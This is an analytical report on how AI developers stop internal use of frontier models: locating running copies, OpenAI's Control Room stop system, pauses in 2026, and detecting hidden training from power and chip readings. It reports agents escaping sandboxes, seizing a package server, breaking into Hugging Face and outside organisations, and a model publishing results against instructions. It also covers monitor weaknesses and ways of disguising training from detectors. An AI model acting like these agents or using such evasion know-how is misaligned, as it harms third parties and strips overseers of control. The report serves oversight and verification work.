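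OpenAI's agents and scripts could miss the same copies if both worked from the same list of machines. It would be better to run two searches that use records with different weaknesses. One team could search the clusters' software while the other compared cloud bills, power use and network traffic with the register. The company could also test the sweeps by having a separate group start some unregistered engines and counting how many are found. This would measure the detection rate directly, but only for hiding places that the group thought of.

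The formula assumes that the same engines exist during both sweeps, which is reasonable for engines that run for days but not for agent sessions that last minutes. The halt may also interrupt the search if the sweeping agents run on the model that the company is trying to stop. The company must then either exempt those agents, and rely on the model to find copies of itself, or switch to scripts and another model before the search is complete.

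## Cutting off a running model

After a developer has found the running copies of a model, shutting them down takes seven steps. Someone decides to stop, the engines refuse new requests, and work already under way ends. Staff then revoke the agents' credentials, unload the weights from the chips and seal the stored files. Finally, they look for programs the agents started that can run without the model. Refusing requests can take less than a minute, but the decision and the final search may take hours or longer.

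### Deciding to stop

A planned halt starts with an order from management or a government, while an emergency stop usually starts with an alert. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company handles these alerts. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting the activity. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within the next 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

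Under this rule, staff don't need proof that something is wrong before they stop it. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, H the harm from letting a real incident continue, and C the cost of a needless pause. Pausing is the better choice when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

If a missed incident would do 99 times as much harm as a needless pause, staff should pause whenever the probability that the alarm is real is above 1%. OpenAI's rule requires a conclusive finding that the alarm is false, which makes sense only if the company thinks a missed incident would be far worse than a needless pause.

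If OpenAI meets both 30-minute targets, an hour could pass before anyone gives the order. Control Room, its system for halting research jobs, may take another 35 seconds to carry it out. An agent writing 50 tokens a second could produce 180,000 tokens in that hour and at most 1,750 more in the last 35 seconds. Eliminating the 35 seconds would shorten the process by only about 1%, so the company could save much more time by deciding faster.

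An hour may still be fast enough for some incidents. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face break-in through its expanded monitoring. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reports. This was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had expanded the monitoring in response to that incident.

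The rule also depends on people following it. NDTV reported that a training run in September continued for about two and a half hours after an alert because it had not stopped automatically and staff were confused about whether it should have.

OpenAI had already said that it wanted to rely less on people. On 2 September it told US House Democrats Greg Casar and Doris Matsui that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) adds that the company had publicly described a plan for tiered responses, with the end goal of fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. Casar called OpenAI's refusal to give them the logs of the July incident deeply concerning. Without the logs, the two members could not check how quickly an automated system would have needed to act.

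Part of the plan was in place by November. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's monitoring system can now send a stop order to Control Room itself if a problem is severe enough. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not said how often Control Room has stopped jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

False alerts are the main reason to have tiers. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor now flags about 100,000 sessions a week, and about 50 cases a week reach a person. If a live monitor stopped every flagged session, it would make about 2,000 stops for each case that now reaches a person. Further checks can remove most of the false alerts, but they take time and may dismiss a real one. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of monitoring before the human response.

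### Refusing new requests

OpenAI's *Control Room* introduced the system on 9 November 2026. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code gets an identifier from Control Room and includes it in every request for model output. Before answering a request, the inference engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a stop order, Control Room records the job as terminated, and every engine the job uses refuses its requests for any model.

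The 35 seconds run from when Control Room receives the order to when the job can make no further progress. The delay comes from the cache, where each engine temporarily stores Control Room's recent answers to reduce the number of checks. Suppose 200 jobs run 250 agents each, and each agent sends a request every five seconds. Without a cache, Control Room would have to answer 10,000 checks a second. If each job uses four engines and each engine can reuse an answer for 35 seconds, the number falls to 200 × 4 / 35, or about 23 a second. But an engine that stored a "yes" just before the stop order arrived will keep accepting the job's requests until that answer expires.

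OpenAI says it is working to bring the delay down to zero. A shorter storage time would reduce the delay but require more checks. Control Room could instead send each stop order to the engines immediately, so that they discard the stored answer. Engineers would then have to handle engines that miss the message, perhaps by keeping the expiry time as a backup.

If the engine checked authorisation only at the start of an answer, a model that reasons for 30,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second could keep generating for up to ten minutes after the stop order. If output halts within 35 seconds, as OpenAI claims, the engine must also cut off answers in progress, although Diario TI and CIOL describe only the refusal of later requests.

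Control Room stops jobs at the engine because OpenAI's research code is a poor place for a critical safeguard. Many teams write and run that code, and they change it often. If each job had its own stop command, every team would have to build it correctly and keep it working, and a badly broken job might never carry out the command. All of OpenAI's research inference passes through a small number of code paths, which the company deploys more centrally, and a check there works even if the job is faulty. But every engine must perform the check, so the design depends on how complete the company's register of engines is.

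The system covers research inference but not the separate infrastructure that serves customers. OpenAI says this infrastructure is already more centralised and its operators can take models offline quickly, but Diario TI points out that the company does not say how long this takes. Stopping the research jobs would not affect an employee whose coding agent runs on the customer infrastructure, so the developer would have to block staff accounts there as well.

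### When the stop system itself breaks

If the engines can't reach Control Room, they refuse all research requests until it is working again, a design known as failing closed. Diario TI reports that this was already active for all research jobs with frontier models at the time of the announcement, and that OpenAI expected to extend it to its other research jobs within days.

Failing closed turns a fault in one service into an outage for all the research that depends on it. If Control Room were available 99.9% of the time, it would be down for about 8.8 hours a year. The hypothetical cluster with 46,000 instances would lose about 400,000 agent-hours. If the system failed open, the agents could keep working, but no stop order would take effect during those 8.8 hours.

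A strong argument for failing closed, at least for the most capable models, is that a fault in the stop system and an emergency can have the same cause. OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access to parts of its research infrastructure in July, and a similar incident could damage the stop system just when the company needed it. If the system fails closed, that damage also cuts off the agents' output. If faults and emergencies were unrelated, failing open would lose only about one stop order in a thousand, which a company might accept for routine stops.

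Two older outages at OpenAI show how far a fault in shared control software can spread, though neither involved a stop system. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* describes a faulty code change in July 2025 to a cluster that managed mainly low-priority work but also some customer inference. The change disrupted one model's service for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT search for about 35. In December 2024, a new service for collecting performance data overloaded the software that manages OpenAI's clusters. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI Tarihindeki En Büyük Kesintinin Nedenini Açıkladı*, engineers noticed the problem minutes before customers did, but could not fix it quickly because the repair required the overloaded servers. OpenAI then promised a way for engineers to reach those servers under any circumstances. Control Room needs similar access, because staff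 must be able to repair it while all research inference is off.

They may also have to do so without AI help. OpenAI expects its models to drive most security work soon, including defence against other models. If those security agents depend on the research engines, they would stop along with the agents they were investigating. The company could run them on separate engines or exempt them from the shutdown, but either option would leave some capable models running during an emergency, and the company would need a separate way to stop them.

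Frequent outages would also give researchers good reason to ask for exemptions, since they could lose a day's work to a software fault. Each exemption would leave another job running when the system failed. Running several copies of the service in different locations would make outages rarer. The cache may also help, since engines could keep running on stored answers during very short interruptions.

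Diario TI writes that OpenAI's figures for the system have no independent validation, and CIOL writes that OpenAI has published no independent benchmark results or independent security assessment. An outside tester could give stop orders at random times, measure how long each job continued to receive output, and repeat the test with Control Room switched off. If all of n independent tests succeed, the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 0.05. Showing that fewer than 1% of stops fail would therefore take about 300 tests, all successful, and the result would apply only to the conditions tested.

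Outsiders may get to run such tests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would independently evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. That scope is broad enough to include Control Room.

### Stopping one job or one model

As OpenAI describes it, Control Room can stop jobs one at a time, but an internal-use halt usually has to stop every use of one model. Suppose 120 running jobs use the halted model and 80 of them also use other models. Staff could terminate all 120, but this would also cut off the 80 from models that the order doesn't cover. A new job could also register and start using the halted model a minute later.

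To halt a model directly, the engine would need to check a second condition before answering:

allow the request = the job is active AND the model is not halted

The 80 mixed jobs could then continue with their other models, and new jobs could not use the halted model. This looks like a small addition because the engine already checks every request and the company can record which model each engine has loaded. The check would still need a rule for fine-tuned and compressed versions, which may have different names.

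*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused access to a model built for long-running tasks after it failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company created new evaluations based on the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access.

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Containers are isolated environments in which programs run. The service later returned with restrictions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Anthropic's online monitor works on a much smaller scale, blocking individual actions.

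| What stops | Example | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Anthropic's online monitor blocks a command | The rest of the agent's session |
| One job | Control Room terminates the job's identifier | Other jobs that use the same model |
| One model | OpenAI pauses access to its long-running model | Other models, including close relatives |
| A shared service | OpenAI shuts down its training containers | Inference that doesn't need the containers |
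| All research inference | Control Room fails closed | Service to customers, and programs that need no model |

A broader stop needs less information. Staff must identify the job at fault to terminate it alone, but they can shut down a whole service without knowing which job is responsible. This makes a broad stop useful in the first hours of an emergency, when the developer is still working out which agents took part. It also interrupts a lot of harmless work, so it is harder to keep in place for weeks.

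### Ending work already under way

When the engines refuse an agent's requests, it can't choose any new steps, but its last command may still be running. If the agent started a large file transfer or a twelve-hour experiment just before the cutoff, that work will continue. The program that connects the agent to its tools may also keep resending the same request. Staff therefore have to end the job's programs as well. Deleting the job's container ends everything inside it, but many cluster managers treat a stopped program as a fault and automatically replace it, so staff also have to cancel any standing instruction to restart the job. Investigators may need the container's contents, so staff should save a copy before deleting it.

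Revoking credentials prevents the remaining programs from reaching other systems. Staff should do this soon after they begin refusing new requests, because a simple script with a valid password can still copy or delete data. How quickly revocation takes effect depends on the type of credential. Some systems look up a password or key each time someone uses it, so deleting it works immediately. Others issue signed tokens, which a server accepts without checking with the issuer until they expire. If a token lasts an hour and staff disable the account after ten minutes, the token may work for another 50 minutes unless they also replace the signing key. Replacing the key invalidates everyone's tokens at once, including those of legitimate services, so it may cause a short outage. Revocation does not stop a program that needs no credentials, such as a calculation on its own machine.

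To unload the weights, the developer ends the engine process, which clears the model and the engine's working record of each session from the chips' memory. The engine then cannot produce output even if the authorisation check is faulty, and the chips are free for other work. But the stored files remain, and anyone with access to them can load the model again. Loading 4 terabytes of weights at 40 gigabytes a second takes only 100 seconds, so unloading is a weak barrier unless the developer also restricts access to the files.

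Sealing the files provides that restriction. Staff encrypt the weights under a new key and delete the unencrypted copies, including backups. The developer can then divide the key among several people so that no one person can unseal the model. In a common method called secret sharing, the key k is the starting value of a curve:

f(x) = k + ax + bx²

Here a and b are random numbers, and each of five key-holders receives one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and therefore k. Two points reveal nothing about k if the calculation uses arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after a large prime. A developer could give some of the points to outsiders, so that its own staff couldn't restart the model alone.

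A halt that exempts customers can't include all of these steps. The engines that serve customers need the weights in memory and must be able to reload them after a restart. The developer can unload its research engines and remove the copies they used, but staff with access to the serving system might still be able to use the model. The halt then depends mostly on the serving engines rejecting requests from the company's own accounts, and on no staff member being able to change that setting alone.

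The last step is to find programs that agents left behind, such as scheduled tasks, background processes and scripts on machines outside the job's container. Operating systems often let these programs keep running after the agent that started them has ended. Staff can trace many of them through the agent's command history, the machine's task schedules and the records of which program started which. If an agent had administrator access to a machine, those records may be incomplete or altered, so erasing the machine and rebuilding it from a clean copy is safer than looking for each program. On machines that belong to someone else, the developer needs the owner's help.

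## What happened when developers stopped internal use in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily stopped part of their internal use of frontier models in 2026. The developers decided what to stop, judged when it was safe to resume and wrote the main public accounts. OpenAI's stops are better documented than Anthropic's.

| What stopped at OpenAI | Trigger | What continued | Length | What allowed a restart |
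|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff access to a model built for long-running tasks, before July | The model got around restrictions in ways that existing evaluations had missed | Further training of the model | OpenAI gave no start date; access returned several weeks before 20 July | New monitoring, tested on past failures |
| Frontier inference in research clusters, where runs could execute code or use tools with internet access, from July | The Hugging Face break-in | Inference without such tools, service to customers | Varied by workload | Review of each workload |
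| Reinforcement learning (RL) on the newest models intended for release, July or August | The break-in, and later the test results for Astra | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, from 7 August | Test results for hacking ability | Astra work that met the rules | At least 11 days for many workloads | Moving each workload to a secure environment |
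| Training, evaluation and tool-using inference with the most capable models, from 20 September | A research model reached the internet | Inference without tools, security testing by agents | 11 days | Repairs, security tests and a ban on internet access |

In its accounts of these decisions, OpenAI mostly writes "we" and does not name the person or committee responsible.

### The model built for long-running tasks

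In May 2026 OpenAI announced that this general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. Staff had limited, monitored access to the model.

In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but others working on the same benchmark had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Pausing the model could not undo this disclosure, though it could prevent another.

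OpenAI paused staff access after several incidents of this kind but kept training the model. The model had tended to forget instructions during long tasks, so OpenAI trained it to remember them. This was nearly the reverse of a training halt, since ordinary use stopped while the weights kept changing.

To decide whether to restore access, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new monitor in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. This is limited evidence, because the company had used the same kinds of failure to design its new evaluations. One of the actions rated low severity was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out.

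After the restart, the monitor could pause a single session and alert the employee using it, who could let the model continue if the alarm was false. These pauses replaced the company-wide stop. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often. By 20 July, the company had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since access returned.

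### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published that account on the day its security staff connected a different model to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's incident report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) give the dates of the main steps.

| Date | What happened | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents probing the research network; on-call staff investigate and advise that the test need not stop | – |
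| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have gained administrator control of a package server, and take it offline | 8 days |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | 2 days |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet | 1 day |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 3 days to the start |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was responsible | 3 days from the end |
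| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests | 3 days |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and begins wider containment | 1 day |
| 23 July | Staff report all work by the model family shut down | 3 days |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a checkpoint that the search had missed | 6 days |

The first alert came two weeks before the break-in and 22 days before OpenAI began stopping the tests. On 27 June, responders detected the problem, but their main mistake was to underestimate how much harm could follow. They correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and knew that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network.

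OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for its highest-priority alerts addresses part of this mistake. The June alarm was correct, so the rule would have required a pause if the monitoring system had given it that priority, but would not have helped if the system had classed the probing as routine behaviour in a hacking test.

Stopping only the run that caused the alert might not have prevented the break-in, because agents in several runs took part. It would probably have been better to stop the whole test while staff compared what different teams knew. In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not know how significant this was.

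OpenAI briefly stopped its hacking tests in early July. Staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they had found. Within a day of restarting the tests, agents had found another way out. OpenAI had relied on repairs to the server and made no corresponding change to the model. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some of the model's attempts to get around restrictions, which may have made it more likely to do the same in tests.

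A narrower stop might also have helped. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Suspending only the unsolved tasks would have left most of the test available and might have removed much of the agents' reason to look for outside help. But OpenAI worked this out only afterwards, and agents stuck on other tasks might have behaved the same way.

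OpenAI's response from 20 July was much broader. It blocked ExploitGym from running and initially cut off all outbound network access from its research sandboxes. It also paused the running of frontier models with tools in its research clusters. OpenAI restored a limited way to execute code "fairly quickly". As workloads were reviewed individually, some could resume under the new controls, while others first needed technical changes. Even lower-risk hacking tests were not automatically allowed to restart.

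Customers kept their access throughout. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when moving internal workloads to secure environments. By 18 August, 29 days after containment began, a significant number of Astra workloads had still not been moved.

OpenAI described the result as "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either. It did estimate that the expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much inference compute as the workloads it monitors, although the share varies between workloads. If the hypothetical cluster that could run 46,000 instances also had to run its own monitoring at that rate, it could run 46,000 / 1.2, or about 38,000. Workloads that resumed therefore may not have returned to their earlier scale.

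### The August restrictions on Astra

Test results led to Astra's restrictions, before any known incident involving the model. On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under the company's safety framework, a model reaches this level if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

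OpenAI announced the finding a day later in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter requirements and allowed the rest to continue. The requirements included isolated test environments, limited network access, stronger encryption of the weights and more monitoring.

This approach has a practical advantage over a fixed period because each team knows what it has to change, and safe work does not have to wait for unsafe work. But OpenAI both wrote the requirements and judged whether each workload met them. It also never published its total number of Astra workloads, so outsiders can't tell from "a significant number" whether the stop affected a tenth of the work or most of it.

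The two-week pause in RL partly overlapped with these restrictions. OpenAI described it in the past tense on 18 August, so it must have begun by 4 August, before the Astra finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* places the pause after the Hugging Face incident and says it halted some Astra training. The pause stopped the attempts made in RL, which count as internal use, and some weight updates.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause. OpenAI used them to study the model's behaviour, test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment before starting its largest planned RL run. A complete halt would cut off this evidence unless the order exempted a few supervised tests. Alternatively, the order could set restart conditions that don't depend on the model's behaviour, such as better-isolated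 machines.

Much internal use continued despite these restrictions. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday dates from mid-August, when many Astra workloads had not yet resumed.

### The September stop

OpenAI's broadest stop came a month later, after a research model in a training run exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access.

| Date | What happened | Time since the previous step |
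|---|---|---|
| 20 September | An alert reaches staff, who acknowledge it | Minutes |
| 20 September | Staff end the run by hand | About two and a half hours |
| 20 September | OpenAI begins a wider pause | The same day |
| 1 October | RL training and internal inference resume | 11 days |
| 23 October | OpenAI publishes its account of the restart | 22 days |

Some reports give a different date for the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates it to 2 September. But according to OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That fits a pause starting on 20 September, since one starting on 2 September would have lasted 29 days.

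The response was far faster than in June and July, when OpenAI took 22 days from the first alert to begin stopping the tests. But under the 30-minute rule, staff should have paused the run about two hours sooner, because they could not rule out a real problem. Staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped automatically. An automatic stop can slow the response if staff assume it has worked, so the alert should also show whether the run is still going.

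A delay can also do more damage in training than in an evaluation, because RL reinforces any attempt that earns a high score by breaking a rule. Two and a half hours may be long enough for many updates to the model. Ending the run prevents more updates but doesn't undo the earlier ones, so the developer must go back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour began or correct it with further training. OpenAI had already seen this kind of reinforcement in a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

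The wider pause covered training, evaluation and tool-using inference with OpenAI's most capable models. It came close to halting internal use of these models as agents, because an agent can do little without tools. Staff could still use the models for work that needed no tools, and the pause did not cover less capable models. OpenAI also exempted agents that tested its defences.

Those tests exposed new flaws, which OpenAI repaired before the restart. It also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems and barred internet access during frontier training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new training setup as an "offline world". This is a stronger condition than on 7 July, when OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after repairing one server.

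The company claimed only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from the monitors. A route could still exist that was difficult to exploit, or that the monitors would detect agents using. In the second case, safety would depend on someone acting on the alert, which took too long on 20 September.

OpenAI had no outside confirmation that all its repairs worked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which had found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems in an earlier pilot review, had not verified the fixes. On 23 October, OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' past activity and had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions. It had restarted before it knew everything its agents had done, and possibly before it knew every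 kind of behaviour the new defences had to prevent.

OpenAI had resumed internal use of the models 22 days before it published its account. Such delays make it hard for outsiders to track the length of a self-reported pause while it is happening. A developer that promises to announce stops should also promise to announce restarts, ideally before they happen.

### Anthropic's pauses

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is the set of tasks, tools and scoring rules with which a model trains.

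In the weeks between, Anthropic had presented itself as less in need of a pause than OpenAI. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the misaligned behaviour that might require a stop like OpenAI's. If "several weeks" means at least three, Anthropic's own RL pause had begun by 10 August. The claim and the pause may be compatible, since Anthropic was pausing selected environments and its claim concerned the need for a broader stop. But Axios readers could easily have concluded that Anthropic had paused nothing.

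Pausing certain types of work has much less effect on a developer's research than stopping all use of a model. An engineer can keep using a coding agent, for instance, while hacking tests or RL environments are paused. Anthropic's pauses addressed the situations in which it thought its models were most dangerous, but large-scale internal use continued, with 30,000 agents on its main platform in August.

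Another limit of the public record is that it includes only the pauses the two companies chose to disclose. OpenAI reported its first pause several weeks after lifting it. Either company may have stopped using other models for a few hours or days without telling anyone, so the known cases are poor evidence of how often such stops happen. They are better evidence of what a large developer can do. For example, OpenAI turned off most tool use by its best models for 11 days, although it published no measure of how much research it lost.

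### Withholding a release while internal use continues

On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI's wider pause was also in force at the time, so two restrictions may have applied to GPT-6.1 Astra for a few days. The pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed "internal inference of our frontier models". The company did not name GPT-6.1 Astra, but the quoted statement contains no exception for models held back from release, so internal use of the model probably resumed, at least for testing.

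If so, the decision protected customers from a fault that could matter more inside OpenAI, where staff can give a model access to code and infrastructure. Researchers need to run such a model to find out why it exceeds its limits, and they can do so in a closed environment. But the same access would let them use it for ordinary research, which cancelling the release does not prevent.

Claude Fable 5 was suspended after its launch. Customers can confirm such a suspension because the service stops answering their requests, but they can't check whether the developer's internal servers still have the same weights loaded and are answering requests from staff.

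## Why outsiders can see training more easily than internal use

A large training run keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, and a power meter outside the data centre could probably detect it. Internal use of a finished model looks much like serving customers. An observer who could confirm that training had stopped might therefore learn almost nothing about whether internal use had stopped.

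### The outward signs

Training is easiest to recognise during pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a vast collection of text. The developer loads copies of the model onto many groups of chips and gives each group a different share of the text. Each group calculates how the model's weights should change to fit its share. The groups then exchange and average their results, so every copy makes the same change. No group can start the next step until the slowest has finished.

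During training, power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements to model a cycle of about one second. The chips calculate for 55% to 80% of each cycle and draw about 30% less power while they exchange results. Inference engines don't share a cycle. Each one keeps adding and dropping its own requests, so one engine's peaks often coincide with another's dips.

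The contrast grows with the number of chips. Suppose the power draw of each of 1,000 groups of chips varies by one unit. In training, the groups' power draws rise and fall together, so the total varies by 1,000 units. If the groups work independently, most of the variation cancels out, and the total typically varies by about √1,000, or 32 units.

Training also sends far more data between groups of chips than internal use does. If the hypothetical 2-trillion-parameter model needs two bytes for each proposed change to a parameter, each copy has about 4 terabytes of results to share at every training step. When the same cluster runs 46,000 instances, together they write 2.3 million tokens a second, or only about 9 megabytes of text at four bytes a token. The chips that run a single engine also exchange a lot of data, but only within a small group.

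A long run gives an observer many chances to notice it. Suppose an instrument has a 10% chance of detecting an activity in any five-minute window, and the windows are independent. It would almost certainly detect an activity that lasts all day (288 windows), but would have only a 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, chance of detecting a half-hour evaluation (six windows).

Training chips exchange so much data that they need fast links, so a training run usually occupies one site or a few close together, and inspectors know where to look. A copy of a model with 4 terabytes of weights can run inference anywhere that has about 21 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Finally, a developer that has promised to stop training has no obvious reason to show the regular pattern of activity that training produces, but it can still need to run inference to serve customers.

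### Where the contrast weakens

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes these signs harder to detect because much of it is inference. In the hypothetical RL run, generating attempts took about 63% of the chip time. If the attempts are long agent sessions, minutes or hours may pass between weight updates, and the developer can run those updates on a small, separate group of chips. A meter for the whole building would then record mostly inference, with a weak or occasional training rhythm.

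Spreading a run over several sites also makes it harder to detect. Each site does a smaller part of the work, so that work stands out less from everything else behind the same meter. The sites may train separately for many steps and combine their results only occasionally, which greatly reduces the traffic between them. A site whose own chips still work in step would keep its rhythm. But Kimpson and colleagues tested only synchronous training, so their results do not cover runs without common steps.

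These changes make training harder to detect without making internal use any easier to detect. Detecting RL updates would be indirect evidence of internal use, because someone has probably been generating attempts, which an internal-use halt normally forbids. But the developer could have stored those attempts before the halt.

### Three claims to check

An outsider needs only one positive observation to confirm that a model is running. For example, an inspector could send fixed prompts to an engine and compare the answers with ones the model gave earlier.

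To confirm that a developer is using the model internally, an outsider also has to know who sent the requests and why. Physical measurements can't show this, because the chips perform the same multiplications for a customer as for one of the developer's own engineers.

The claim that the model has stopped everywhere is the hardest to confirm, because it applies to every chip that could hold a copy. Finding no running copy on a thousand servers does not rule out one on another server, or on the same servers an hour later. If customers keep their access, the model will still be running, and the outsider must instead establish that no copy answers the developer's own requests.

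*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification in a similar way. An outsider must check that a company's declared work is what the company claims, and that no undeclared work is happening in known or hidden data centres. The paper proposes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the traffic between chips, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

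Their proposals cover work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Most large training runs do, and an internal agent service might, but a secret team running a few copies of the model would not. They also warn that it will be possible to circumvent the technical methods until much more research is done, while the methods that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation.

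### Chip registers and cloud providers

A chip register lists who owns each advanced chip and where it is. This helps an outsider estimate how much computing power a developer has and which buildings to inspect. But halting internal use leaves the chips in place, so the register would look the same before, during and after the halt. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue more generally that registering and locating chips isn't enough unless the regulator also knows what the chips are doing.

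Cloud providers are in a better position than other outsiders to know whether a developer is training a model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that governments use them as intermediaries that act as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers" of AI rules. A provider already knows who rents its chips and for how long. To enforce a rule on training, it also has to distinguish training from other work, preferably without reading its customers' data.

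Rahman and Tajdari tested whether nine of a chip's built-in readings, including power, temperature and memory use, are enough to tell training from everything else. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip and trained a classifier, which was right 98.2% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 3.06%. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest kinds of disguised training when it had been given no earlier examples of that kind.

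Even at the rates reported for the main result, the classifier would raise many false alarms in a large fleet. If 1,000 of 100,000 rented chips were secretly used for training, it would flag about 989 of them and about 3,029 others, so only about a quarter of the flagged chips would be training. Repeated readings would help only if the errors changed from one reading to the next.

Even if the classifier were perfectly accurate, it couldn't show whether a developer had stopped internal use, because serving customers and running internal agents are both inference. The provider could look at its bills instead, but a developer often rents the same servers for both purposes, and the bill doesn't show which requests came from staff.

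A developer can also split its work among several providers so that no single company sees the full scale. If it owns its data centres, there may be no independent provider. The developer then controls the software that reports the chip readings, and Rahman and Tajdari's method works only if the hardware prevents the developer from altering or replacing those readings.

### Power and heat

An outside sensor removes the need to rely on the operator's own readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. It relied especially on the short, deep dip in power that occurs when the chip updates the weights.

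Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of chip but needed no examples of forbidden work. The detector learned what the current looks like during permitted inference and when the chip is idle, and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The model had only 168 million parameters, so the test is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a frontier system that spans thousands of chips.

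The evidence for whole buildings comes only from simulations. Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector that follows the training rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each one over no more than half a second.

| Test | Sensor | Main result | False alarms | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings from nine chip types | 98.2% accuracy | 3.06% of non-training runs | 43% on the hardest disguised training |
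| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one chip | 97% accuracy across three kinds of work | Not a separate headline figure | 48–88% for small updates mixed with inference; an extra rule raised this to at least 98% |
| Kimpson | Current probe on one chip, with recordings of permitted work | All 188 hidden episodes caught | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None of the 188 caught with a faulty set of recordings |
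| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated building meter | At least 96% of undisguised training caught | 1% of five-minute windows | 27% of windows under the strongest disguise |

Disguising training makes it less efficient. Gargiulo and Kulp's four methods reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. In the building simulation, the best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each training step. In small-scale tests, this required 93% to 267% more computing power to reach the same result. The detector would still catch at least 87% of such runs within a day.

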